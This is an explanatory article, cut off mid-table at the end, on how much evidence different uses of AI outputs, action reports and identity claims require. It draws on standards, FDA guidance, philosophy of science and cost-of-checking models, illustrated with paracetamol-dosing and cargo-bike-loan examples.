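# Verifying AI Outputs, Actions and Identity Claims: How Much Checking a Use Requires

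## What it means to verify an AI claim

Verifying an AI claim means gathering evidence on whether something an AI system has said meets a stated requirement. The claim can be the content of an answer, a report that the system has done something or has permission to do it, or a statement of who or what is speaking. Most of the vocabulary comes from software engineering, auditing and measurement science. How much evidence a claim needs depends on its intended use, meaning the decision or action that will be based on it, who will make that decision, and the circumstances.

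Suppose a chatbot produces the sentence "The maximum dose of paracetamol for an adult is 4 grams in 24 hours," and three people use it. A nursing student copies it into her private revision notes, a journalist puts it in a published article on painkillers, and a doctor relies on it to write a prescription for a patient who weighs 41 kilograms and has liver disease. The student may only need to glance at the figure to see that it is not absurd, because she will meet it again in lectures and textbooks. The journalist should confirm the amount, unit and period in a current drug reference, because her readers may act on the number without looking it up. The doctor could make the same check, find that the sentence matches the reference, and still harm the patient, because the general adult limit can be too high for a small person with a damaged liver. He also needs the reference's advice on low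 body weight and liver impairment, the patient's records, and a list of anything else the patient takes that contains paracetamol.

Regulators sort uses in a similar way. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that contain generative AI. One reply, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), describes the paper's framework as having two axes: how independently a device acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be.

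### Verification and validation

The most widely used definitions come from quality management. The international standard ISO 9000 defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Its definition of validation is almost the same, except that the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes both definitions in its glossary, under *verification* and *validation*. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm summarised verification as the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation as "Are we building the right product?"

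A doctor who compares the chatbot's sentence with the general adult entry in a drug reference is verifying it. Validation means establishing that this is the right entry to use for the patient. In this case it is not, even though the sentence matches it.

In *2.44 verification*, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement science, defines verification much as ISO 9000 does. JCGM's *2.45 validation* then defines validation as verification in which the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use. The committee's example is a procedure that laboratories ordinarily use to measure nitrogen in water but may also validate for human serum. A company that has checked a summarising tool on news articles and wants to use it on medical records is in a similar position, because its earlier results cover only news articles.

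Usage beyond these definitions is inconsistent. Boehm's article also formally defined validation as evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements, which is close to what ISO 9000 calls verification. NIST's glossary includes a very similar definition from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, on the same page as ISO's. SEBoK, an online reference work for that profession, lists several competing definitions of each word. Its *Verification (glossary)* entry includes "The system was built right", and its *Validation (glossary)* entry includes "The right system was built". The training firm Management Concepts reverses Boehm's questions on its website, putting "the right solution" under verification.

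People who check identities distinguish validation from verification in yet another way. In the identity guidelines from which NIST takes some of its glossary, validation means confirming that an applicant's documents and attributes are authentic and accurate, and verification means confirming that the applicant is the person described. A border officer validates a passport by examining its security features, then verifies the traveller by comparing the photograph with the traveller's face.

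Auditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2019), which ISO/IEC confirmed as current in 2025. It distinguishes verification from validation by time. Verification confirms that a claim about past events is truthful, while validation confirms only that a claim about projected outcomes is plausible. Under this standard, auditors would verify an AI agent's report that it moved a database last night and validate its estimate that tonight's move will take four hours. The standard's introduction lists artificial intelligence among the fields to which auditors might extend these methods.

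The confusion with the most practical effect arises within AI, where machine-learning developers often use "validation" for curating data or tuning a model, which are part of building it. The FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), notes that this conflicts with the regulatory meaning, which is evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of a specific intended use. It advises manufacturers not to use the word for training and tuning when they apply to market a device. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reported that the agency had made finalising it a priority for the coming fiscal year. A vendor who advertises a "validated" model may therefore mean only that its engineers tuned the model on a separate set of data,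 so the buyer has to ask which requirement the vendor tested and for which use.

### Output, action and identity claims

ISO/IEC define a claim as information that a client declares, and add that it should be clearly identifiable and possible to evaluate consistently against requirements. A message from an AI system often contains several claims, which the reader has to separate. Suppose a hospital ward receives this message from a software agent: "This is the pharmacy's dosing assistant. I have updated Mrs Novak's chart. Her new limit is 2 grams of paracetamol a day."

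The statement about the limit is an output claim, which is a claim about content. Evidence for or against it could come from a drug reference, Mrs Novak's liver tests, or a pharmacist who recalculates the limit from her weight and condition. NIST's *Verification*, a lexicon for forensic scientists, lists the general methods as doing alternative calculations, comparing a new design specification with a proven one, running tests and demonstrations, and reviewing documents before they are issued.

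"I have updated Mrs Novak's chart" is an action claim, so the evidence for it is in the chart, not in pharmacology. A nurse can open the chart and see whether the new limit is in the right patient's record, with a time and an author that the records system entered without the agent's help. Action claims also cover permission. If the agent says it is allowed to change charts, the relevant evidence is an approval or an access rule from someone with the authority to give one, because a change can be complete and medically correct but still unauthorised.

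The opening sentence is an identity claim. Any program or person could produce those words, so they are very weak evidence. Something an impostor could not easily copy is much stronger evidence. The identity definitions that NIST collects describe comparing a person's credentials (something the person knows, has or is) with credentials the person proved earlier. For a software agent, the counterpart might be a cryptographic key or an account that the hospital issued. The same difficulty arises when a chatbot names the company that built it, or when someone presents a text as written by a human.

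An AI's output, its account of its actions and its claimed identity can each be wrong while the others are right. For example, the genuine assistant may enter a correct dose limit in the wrong patient's chart, and an impostor may quote the right dose.

### Errors, base rates and independence

A fallible check can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is relying on a wrong claim, as when the ward gives 4 grams to a patient whose limit is 2. False rejection is discarding or redoing a correct claim, as when a pharmacist holds back a correct prescription for an hour while she queries it. Measurement standards call the risks of these errors consumer's risk and producer's risk, because the customer suffers when a bad item gets through and the manufacturer suffers when an inspector scraps a good one. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) describes how to choose acceptance limits that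 balance the two risks. For a given instrument or checker, a tighter limit makes false acceptance less likely and false rejection more likely. The losses from both kinds of error also help determine the break-even error rate, above which a check is worth making.

Someone has to decide what qualifies as an error before anyone can count errors. Auditors call a misstatement material when it is significant to the intended users. A misspelt drug name in a student's notes is probably immaterial, but a misplaced decimal point in a prescription is material. Ground truth is the answer that a scorer treats as correct. A hospital scoring an AI system's readings of scans might, for instance, use the majority reading of three radiologists. Ground truth can be wrong, and if the majority misreads a scan, the hospital will mark a correct AI reading as an error.

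The base rate is the share of claims that are wrong before anyone checks them, such as 5 in every 100 dose suggestions. It strongly affects what a check's result means. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI outputs (5%) are wrong and 950 are good, and a check catches 80% of the wrong outputs but mistakenly flags 5% of the good ones. On average, the check flags 40 wrong outputs, misses 10, and flags 47.5 good ones.

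| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good outputs | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 87.5 | 912.5 | 1,000 |

Of the 87.5 flagged outputs, 40 are wrong, or about 46%, so discarding every flagged output would throw away more good work than bad. Of the 912.5 outputs that pass, 10 are wrong, or about 1.1%, down from 5% before the check. A student could accept that error rate, but a hospital that filled prescriptions from the passed outputs without further checking would get about one dose in every 91 wrong.

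The general formulas follow from the same table. Write *p* for the base rate of wrong outputs, *d* for the share of wrong outputs that the check catches and *f* for the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flagged outputs that are wrong = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

share of passed outputs that are wrong = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

The same check gives different results when the base rate of errors changes. When 20% of outputs are wrong, 80% of flags are correct and 5% of passed outputs are wrong. When only 0.5% of outputs are wrong, about 7% of flags are correct, or roughly twelve false alarms for each real error. A supplier who quotes only *d* and *f* therefore leaves out the base rate, which the user also needs.

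A single accuracy figure is an even worse way to judge a check. In the worked example, the check gives the right verdict on 942.5 of the 1,000 outputs, an accuracy of 94.25%. A process that passed every output would be right on 950 of them, or 95%, but would catch no errors.

Whether a second check catches the 10 errors that get through the first depends on how independent it is. Evidence is independent when it does not share its sources of error with the claim or with the other evidence. A second chatbot that learned from much the same web pages may repeat the first one's wrong dose, but a new measurement of the patient's weight cannot be affected by either chatbot's mistakes. If a second check of the same quality makes its errors independently, it will catch 8 of the remaining 10 and leave 2. It will also flag about 45 more good outputs, which brings the false rejections to about 93. If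 the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first, it will catch none of the 10, and a user who sees two passes may become more confident without any new evidence.

ISO/IEC list self-review, in which a person or body reviews its own work, as a threat to a checker's impartiality, along with financial self-interest and too much familiarity with the party being checked. They also distinguish between checkers inside the organisation that provides the claim, checkers with a user's interest in it, and third parties with neither tie. An AI system that checks its own answer is a clear case of self-review, although it can still catch a mistake in its first attempt.

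### The range of checks

The recipient of an AI claim can check it in ways that range from a few seconds of reading to a formal proof. The table lists these checks in rough order of effort. The rows on system records and credentials are for action and identity claims.

| Check | What a favourable result establishes |
|---|---|
| A glance | The claim is not obviously absurd, incomplete or off the subject |
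| Opening the cited source | The source exists and supports the claim as worded |
| Recalculation by another route | Two methods give the same answer |
| Running tests | The output behaved as expected in the cases tested |
| Inspecting a random sample | The error rate of the whole batch is probably below some limit |
| An automated checker | A checker with certain error rates found no fault |
| Expert human review | A competent person found no fault in the time available |
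| Reading the affected system's own records | The system recorded the action |
| Checking a credential | The party holds a key, account or document that someone issued to the claimed identity |
| A machine-checked proof | The result follows from the stated specification and assumptions, if the proof checker is sound |

The effort a check takes is a poor guide to whether a use requires it. A proof that an infusion pump's software follows its dosing formula would be very strong verification, but it would not help a patient with liver disease if the formula didn't account for that condition. Looking at the patient's blood tests would take a minute and bear directly on whether the dose is safe.

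A favourable result can also go out of date. *Conformity assessment*, a set of guidelines for auditing programmes, describes a verification statement as normally a one-off, based on the information available at the time and with no period of validity. Anyone relying on an AI claim therefore has to watch for changes in both the AI and the source used to check it, since a provider may replace the model behind a chatbot and a publisher may revise the dose in a drug reference.

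## Stating the claim, its intended use and the evidence that use requires

A decision usually depends on only some of the claims in an AI answer. To work out what to check, a user can split the answer into separate claims and mark the ones the decision depends on. The user can then state who will use those claims, by what method and in what circumstances, and write down what result would count as enough before looking for evidence.

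Suppose a company that makes bicycle brakes already sells some of them to manufacturers of electric cargo bikes and wonders whether to expand. A manager asks an AI system for a one-page summary of the market. Its main paragraph reads:

> European sales of electric cargo bikes reached €1.2 billion in 2025 and are growing by 15% a year. Three manufacturers account for 60% of sales. Manufacturers raised prices by 8% in 2025 because batteries became more expensive. Demand from delivery firms will remain strong until 2028.

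### Splitting an output into claims

The paragraph has four sentences but at least six claims. The sentence about prices claims both that they rose 8% and that batteries caused the rise, and a manufacturer's price list could confirm the first without showing the second. Splitting the text into claims also reveals missing details. "Growing by 15% a year" could refer to money or to the number of bikes, and to last year or the last five years. The manager has to decide which meaning matters before she looks for a source, since figures for any of them could seem to confirm the sentence.

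The page also implies that it leaves out nothing important. Checking each sentence would not test this, because every sentence could be true even if the page omitted that a government subsidy for cargo bikes ends next year. If the decision depends on the page being complete, its completeness belongs on the list as a separate claim.

The manager first uses the page at a meeting where colleagues will decide whether to spend two weeks studying the market. They would do so for any market above €200 million that is not shrinking. She writes down that threshold, finds a trade association's figures in ten minutes and stops. Her colleagues would make the same decision even if the market were half the size the AI system stated.

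Three months later the company asks a bank for a loan to build a production line, and attaches the same page. Repayments of €500,000 a year would start in two years, and the company's cargo-bike brakes now bring in €400,000 a year that could go towards them. By then that income will have reached €529,000 if it grows at 15% a year, but only €484,000 if it grows at 10%. It must grow by at least about 11.8% a year to cover the repayments, because 400,000 × 1.118² is roughly 500,000. The meeting needed to know only that sales were not falling, but the bank's credit officer needs to know the growth rate to within about three percentage points.

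She also needs to know how much the number of bikes sold grew, because the company sells its brakes by the bike. If sales in euros rose by 15% while prices rose by 8%, the number of bikes rose by only about 6.5% (1.15 / 1.08 = 1.065). At that rate the income would reach about €454,000. A credit officer who found the 15% figure in a reliable source would have verified the claim, but could still approve a loan the company cannot repay from this income.

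| Claim | Enough for the meeting | Enough for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Sales were €1.2 billion in 2025 | One independent source gives more than €200 million | Independent sources agree to within 20% for the countries where the company sells |
| Sales are growing by 15% a year | Sales did not fall last year | Shipment records show growth of at least 12% a year in the number of bikes |
| Three manufacturers account for 60% | No check | The company's order book shows how much it depends on each of them |
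| Prices rose by 8% | No check | Price lists from the main manufacturers agree |
| Batteries caused the price rise | No check | No check, since repayment does not depend on the cause |
| Demand will remain strong until 2028 | No check | Signed orders cover the first year's repayments |
| The page omits nothing important | A colleague who knows the trade reads it | A search finds no planned change in subsidies or road rules that would cut sales |

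The credit officer should fill in the right-hand column before she sees any results. Otherwise, once she has spent a day on the file and the borrower is waiting, she may accept a growth rate of 11% as close enough to 12%.

### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker explains in detail why the same page can be good enough for one use and not for another. *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) is about scientific models, though she intended its definitions to apply to other tools too. She argues that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. They usually know that the model is false in some respects, because they simplified it on purpose. Parker therefore thinks that trying to confirm the model itself makes little sense and can lead people to trust results it cannot support.

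Parker defines two kinds of adequacy for a purpose. A tool is adequate in a single instance if and only if using it then achieves the purpose. If a climate scientist correctly concludes from a model that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, the model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often give her wrong answers about other changes in the climate. A tool is adequate across a type of use if using it in cases of that type is very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether a storm surge will exceed dangerous levels in the next 48 hours. It has to work for those forecasters, with their usual procedure and in ordinary conditions. Parker adds that how likely success must be can depend on the purpose's importance.

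A bank choosing an AI tool for all its market research needs the tool to be adequate across that type of use, and can test it on a sample of past markets. The credit officer needs only the page in front of her to be adequate in this instance. Finding that its growth figure is correct would help her decide on the loan, but it would give the bank little evidence about the tool, which may have been correct by chance. A good record across many markets would also not guarantee that today's figure is correct.

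Adequacy depends on the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal together. In the loan example, these are the cargo-bike market, the credit officer, her repayment calculation, the time and records available to her, and the decision whether to lend. Parker gives examples of models that fail for reasons other than a poor match with the target. Vibration in a room can disrupt a sensitive physical model in a teaching demonstration. A set of equations can be very accurate but too complex for its users to see the explanation in it. A simplification in a computer model can amplify common errors in the input data, although the model would work well if scientists had a better way of estimating those data. Similarly, an accurate figure for growth in euros can be inadequate if the credit officer's method needs growth in bikes.

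Parker also notes that evaluators often cannot judge the parts of a model separately, because an error in one part may cancel an error in another. This limits what a user can learn by checking claims one at a time. If an AI system overstates the number of bikes sold by 10% and understates their average price by 10%, its total sales figure will be only 1% too low. That total is accurate enough for the meeting, but a brake manufacturer planning its output could not rely on either of the figures behind it.

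The best evidence that a tool is adequate comes from testing it in the kind of use intended, but this is sometimes impossible or too dangerous. For example, scientists can't cause a nuclear accident to test a model of how radioactive material spreads. They can test the model on other materials in other places, but Parker warns that success over flat land is weak evidence about a reactor surrounded by hills. Similarly, an AI tool's good record on the car market is indirect evidence about how well it will do on cargo bikes, and that evidence is weaker if fewer public figures exist for cargo bikes.

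One of Parker's examples also supports writing down the standard in advance. The developers of a water-policy model for the Rhine delta judged it adequate after giving favourable answers to a list of questions about its design and performance. Parker observes that they did not explain why those answers, taken together, were enough.

When evaluators cannot tell whether a model is adequate for a purpose, Parker says they can look for an easier purpose that is still useful. This answers the possible objection that the approach asks too much because such cases will be common. For example, a climate model that cannot predict a change to within a stated margin may still show what could happen. Similarly, a credit officer who cannot establish that demand will last until 2028 can use the page as a list of questions for the borrower. Looking for an easier purpose will not always work, and in the abstract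 of another work, *Model Evaluation* (2024), Parker accepts that confident conclusions about a model's quality are sometimes hard to reach.

Another objection is that Parker's account blames accurate models for their users' failings. Parker replies that such a model is inadequate only for that use, and that the remedy may be to change the method or the circumstances. For example, the credit officer could use the same page safely if she first converted euros into bikes.

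### When the producer does not know the use

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extended this approach to data, including data that researchers have cleaned, combined or corrected. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, disputes the extension. Using an example from microbiome bioinformatics, the computational study of communities of microbes, she argues that separation between the people who generate data and the people who use them can make adequacy for purpose a poor way to evaluate the data.

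The cargo-bike page has this problem. The developer of the AI system knew nothing about either use, and the manager who requested the page knew about the meeting but not the loan, so neither could have certified the page as adequate for the bank.

The objection shows that a producer's general assurance that data are adequate is worth little without a stated use, but it doesn't undermine the idea of adequacy itself, because data can serve a purpose their producer never foresaw. Bokulich and Parker describe how geoscientists later recalibrated readings from the accelerometers and gyroscopes that the Mars rover Curiosity carried for navigation, and used them to measure small changes in gravity and estimate the density of the rock below. The geoscientists could judge whether the data were adequate for the new purpose because they knew how the instruments worked and what needed correcting.

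Bokulich and Parker recommend that the record accompanying a dataset include its original purpose and later modifications. This answers much of the objection when the record reaches the next user. It does not help when the producer doesn't know how the data will be used and the user doesn't know how they were produced. This is often the case with AI outputs, since a reader of the page may not know what the manager asked for or which sources the system used. The manager could send the bank her request, its date, the list of sources and a note that she had checked only the size and direction of sales. Without such a record, the credit officer has to establish every figure she needs from other sources.

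### The FDA's seven steps

The US FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a procedure for one group of high-stakes uses, AI models that produce information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It excludes drug discovery, as well as internal work such as drafting documents if that work does not affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of studies. The agency published the document in January 2025 and still listed it as a draft, "Not for implementation", in June 2026. Even a final version would only recommend the procedure, and companies could use other approaches.

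The steps are:

1. Define the question that the AI model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and what other evidence the company will use with it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

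Model risk combines influence (how much the model's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence) and consequence (how serious the result of a wrong decision would be). The FDA places the two ratings on a grid and does not multiply them, though people often describe model risk as influence times consequence. A company should rate consequence by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, without considering how the company uses the model.

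The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants from their laboratory values and other baseline characteristics, so that they can go home. The model's influence is high because it alone would decide who goes home, and the consequence of a wrong decision is high because someone could have the reaction at home without proper treatment. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

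Drug B comes in multi-dose vials, and an AI system examines images of every vial to check its fill volume. The consequence of a wrong volume is high because it could lead to medication errors, but the manufacturer also measures a representative sample from each batch by an independent method. The FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium. This rating makes most sense for decisions about whole batches. A sample could reveal that a machine is underfilling many vials, but it would probably miss a single bad one. For most vials in the example, the AI system would be the only volume check.

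The examples stop at the third step because the FDA considers that the right plan depends on the project. It asks for stricter performance criteria and more documentation when the risk is high. A full plan describes the model, the data used to build it and how the company will test it. The test data should be independent of the development data and resemble the data the model will receive in use. Performance estimates should include confidence intervals. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. The FDA also encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with the agency before they begin, so that both sides know what they expect of the results.

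If the evidence in the seventh step is insufficient for the risk, the FDA lists five options. Drug A's developer could:

- reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, such as a doctor's assessment of each participant
- test the model more rigorously or add to the data used to develop it
- introduce controls, for example by having a nurse monitor participants at home
- change the modelling approach
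- reject or revise the context of use, perhaps by keeping everyone in hospital and using the model only to decide whom nurses visit first

These measures also apply to the loan. A signed three-year order from a cargo-bike manufacturer would reduce the AI summary's influence on the decision without making the summary more accurate. A smaller loan would reduce the consequence of a wrong decision.

### Standards for engineers and lawyers

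The FDA took its ideas about questions, context of use and risk from V&V 40, an engineering standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote for physics-based computer models of medical devices. The standard, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), requires more credibility the more a decision relies on the model and the more serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Identity standards also set stricter checks for higher assurance levels.

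V&V 40 helps engineers decide how rigorous their checks must be, and leaves the methods to other standards. According to *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents*, V&V 40 divides credibility into factors under verification, validation and applicability. Verification includes software quality, numerical error and user mistakes. Validation covers how the model compares with physical tests, including the quality of the test samples and conditions. Applicability covers whether those tests are relevant to the context of use.

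*Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* applies the framework to artificial heart valves. A simulation of how well blood flows through a valve may fully replace a laboratory experiment, so it has high influence. Simulation has less influence when engineers assess whether the valve could cause clots or damage blood cells, because they combine it with experiments.

An engineer can tolerate less error when a result is close to the point where the decision would change. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* discusses a model that predicts whether stress in flowing blood will damage red cells. Suppose damage begins at 600 units of stress and the model can be wrong by 50. A prediction of 100 is safe despite the error, but a prediction of 560 is not, because the true value could be 610. According to the paper, engineers often decide subjectively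 whether a model is validated well enough, even after carefully measuring its uncertainty.

V&V 40 suits some AI uses better than others. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, notes that the standard implicitly assumes engineers can compare a model with well-controlled laboratory tests planned in advance. The FDA's guidance on device models, finalized in November 2023, extends the approach to other kinds of evidence. Engineers could quite easily run a controlled test on an AI system that reads images of vials, but not on a forecast of demand for cargo bikes in 2028, so a lender using that forecast would have to rely more on other evidence or limit the loan.

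Lawyers in the United States have a less formal standard, Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. It is advisory, since state authorities set and enforce the rules for lawyers. The ABA concludes that the appropriate amount of independent verification depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses a specialised legal tool to generate ideas may need to check less than one who relies on AI for legal research, particularly if experience gives good reason to trust the tool.

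In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts. The lawyer may not need to read them all if an earlier check on a smaller set, read in full, found the summaries accurate. The strength of this reasoning depends on how similar the two sets of contracts are. A test on standard leases would be weak evidence about contracts negotiated clause by clause.

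The ABA allows much less discretion for documents that go to a court. Lawyers must review AI output before submitting it, including the citations, and correct false statements of law or fact, omissions of controlling authority and misleading arguments. The opinion has no equivalent of the FDA's risk grid, so in most of their work lawyers must decide how much to check. The lack of a grid makes the opinion easier to apply to a small task, but two careful lawyers could disagree about how much checking the same task needs.

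### Inductive risk

The FDA and ASME both require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid doing the same. He assumes that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves an empirical hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is a value judgement. For example, Rudner thought people should be much more confident before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

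Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should give the probability of a hypothesis, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the choice of action to others. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and the consequences of error differ between them, so no single threshold for accepting it would suit them all. For example, an 80% probability that cargo-bike sales are growing fast enough to cover the loan would be ample for the meeting but might be too low for the bank.

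Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% is still accepting the hypothesis that 80% is the right probability, and has to decide whether the evidence for it is sufficient. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief does not involve accepting a hypothesis about it. Heather Douglas raised a different difficulty in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to classify borderline liver samples before anyone could calculate a result. Counting doubtful samples as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, and discounting them makes missing a real danger more likely. Reporting a probability at the end does not remove the effect of those choices.

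Jeffrey is persuasive about producers who do not know how people will use their results. They have no good basis for choosing a threshold, and a probability or a range is more useful to later readers than a verdict. Many AI outputs give neither, such as "Demand from delivery firms will remain strong until 2028." The system's developers, who did not know about the loan, made training choices that affect how readily it makes such unqualified assertions and how often it expresses doubt. The credit officer can ask the system for a range and its evidence, but she would still need to find out whether its stated probabilities are reliable.

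Someone must also act on the result. Given a sound estimate of 80%, the bank can lend, refuse or pay for more evidence. Waiting is also a decision if the company will lose its supplier in the meantime. Whether 80% is enough depends on how much the bank would lose on a bad loan and how much it would give up by refusing a good one.

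## Comparing the cost of a check with the cost of an error

A check is worth making if, on average, it prevents losses larger than its cost. Suppose the brake company in the loan example also uses an AI system to read customers' orders and enter them in its production schedule. A clerk can compare each entry with the original order, or the company can trust the entries and start production.

### The break-even error rate

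The calculation uses *p*, *d* and *f* from the base-rate formulas (the chance that a claim is wrong, the share of errors that the check catches and the share of correct claims that it flags by mistake). It also needs four costs:

- *L*, the loss from relying on a wrong claim
- *r*, the cost of repairing an error that the check catches
- *c*, the cost of making the check
- *h*, the cost of each false alarm

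A user who relies on the claim without checking it has an expected loss of *pL*. A user who checks pays *c* every time. If the claim is wrong, the check either catches the error, which then costs *r* to repair, or misses it, which costs *L*. If the claim is right, there is still a chance *f* of a false alarm. The expected cost with the check is therefore

*c* + *pdr* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fh*

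This is less than *pL* when

*pd*(*L* − *r*) > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fh*

The left side is the loss that the check prevents, and the right side is the cost of the check and its false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the break-even error rate:

*p** = (*c* + *fh*) / (*d*(*L* − *r*) + *fh*)

Suppose comparing an entry with the order costs €10 of the clerk's time and catches 80% of errors, and a wrong entry leads to €500 worth of unusable brakes. If repairs and false alarms cost nothing, the break-even error rate is 10 / (0.8 × 500), or 2.5%. For an order on which a mistake would cost €50,000, it is 0.025%, or one error in 4,000 orders. An AI system that gets 1% of entries wrong can therefore go unchecked on the first kind of order but not on the second.

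More realistic figures for repairs and false alarms change the break-even rate only slightly here. If correcting a caught error costs €50 and 5% of correct entries lead to an unnecessary €40 query, the rate for the smaller orders rises from 2.5% to 3.3%. The cost of repair matters more when it is close to the loss from an uncaught error. If that loss were only €60, the check would save at most 0.8 × (60 − 50) = €8 per order, which would not cover its €10 cost even if every entry were wrong.

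A stronger check is worth using only if the extra errors it catches would cost more than the extra checking. Suppose the clerk could instead phone each customer, which costs €40 and catches 95% of errors. When 10% of entries are wrong, phoning saves an average of €7.50 per order after its cost, while the €10 comparison saves €30. The call costs €30 more and catches only another 15% of errors, so it is the better choice only if more than 40% of entries are wrong. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the same rule for chains of AI agents. In that model, a check on what one agent passes to the next removes only inherited errors, so even a perfect check has limited value if the next agent makes most of the mistakes itself. A user can also run the cheaper check first and use the stronger one only for doubtful cases.

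### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a version of this rule for factories in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). He called the cost of inspecting one incoming part *k*₁, and the cost of dismantling, repairing and retesting an assembly that fails because of a bad part *k*₂. If even the worst batch is likely to have a share of bad parts below *k*₁/*k*₂, the factory should inspect nothing. If even the best batch is likely to have a share above that threshold, the factory should inspect every part. For example, if inspecting a part costs €1 and a failed assembly costs €50, the threshold is 2%.

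This is the break-even rule for a perfect check, with *d* = 1, *f* = 0 and *k*₂ standing for the extra cost of finding a fault late. The rule is all-or-none because every part has the same chance of being bad, so if inspecting one part lowers the expected cost, inspecting any other does too.

Deming assumed that inspection finds every bad part, that any bad part left in an assembly will fail the final test, and that the supplier's process is stable. All three assumptions often fail for AI outputs. Checks miss errors, a wrong figure in a report may never be noticed, and an AI system may do well on short orders and badly on handwritten ones. When the error rate could be above or below the threshold, inspecting a sample can help determine which it is.

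*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a similar threshold for people who check AI drafts. It models checking as a search where each extra minute is less likely than the last to find an error. Checking saves time only if the error rate exceeds the average time needed to find an error, divided by the difference between the time the error would take up later and the time needed to repair it now. If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes of later work if it is missed, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

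Above the threshold, Lijo's ideal checker spends longer on less reliable drafts, about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are wrong and less than a minute when 1% are. Either way, errors get through in 0.85% of drafts. A better AI system saves this checker time but does not reduce the errors that reach the user until its own error rate falls below 0.85%. The exact result did not hold when Lijo simulated search curves with other shapes.

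### Value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is how much some evidence improves the expected result of a person's best decision. The evidence is worth gathering if it costs less than that. In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), this condition means that a buyer who can inspect work before choosing it should inspect it only if the expected improvement in the choice is at least the cost of inspection.

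The break-even rule applies when the user would otherwise rely on the claim unchecked. It can overstate the value of a check when the user has a better alternative. Suppose 10% of the AI system's entries are wrong, each error costs €500, and a clerk could enter an order correctly by hand for €30. Unchecked entries cost an average of €50 per order, so without a check the company should enter orders by hand. With a perfect check, it would redo one entry in ten by hand, which adds an average of €3 per order to the price of the check. The check is therefore worth at most €30 − €3 = €27 per order, although the break-even rule gives 0.1 × (€500 − €30) = €47.

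Evidence has no value for a decision it cannot change, however accurate it is. The brake company's managers would have studied any stable market above €200 million, so once they knew this market was far larger, they had no use for a more precise figure. A check is similarly worthless if the company will start production whatever the clerk finds.

### The cost of the whole job

Before deciding how to check an AI system's work, a user can ask whether using it saves anything at all. It does when

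generation + review + expected rework < doing the work oneself

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses this accounting for a worker who redoes the whole task after finding an error. A full comparison would also include the expected loss from errors that remain in the AI's output after checking and from errors in work people do themselves.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated these costs for OpenAI's models on 220 professional tasks, such as drafting legal documents and building spreadsheets. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's draft took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's 39% of the time.

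If an expert tries GPT-5 once, reviews the draft and redoes the task whenever the draft is not the better one, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. The table shows the same calculation for each model, and the result if the expert instead keeps requesting new drafts until one is good enough.

| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speed, generation only | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries |
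|---|---|---|---|---|
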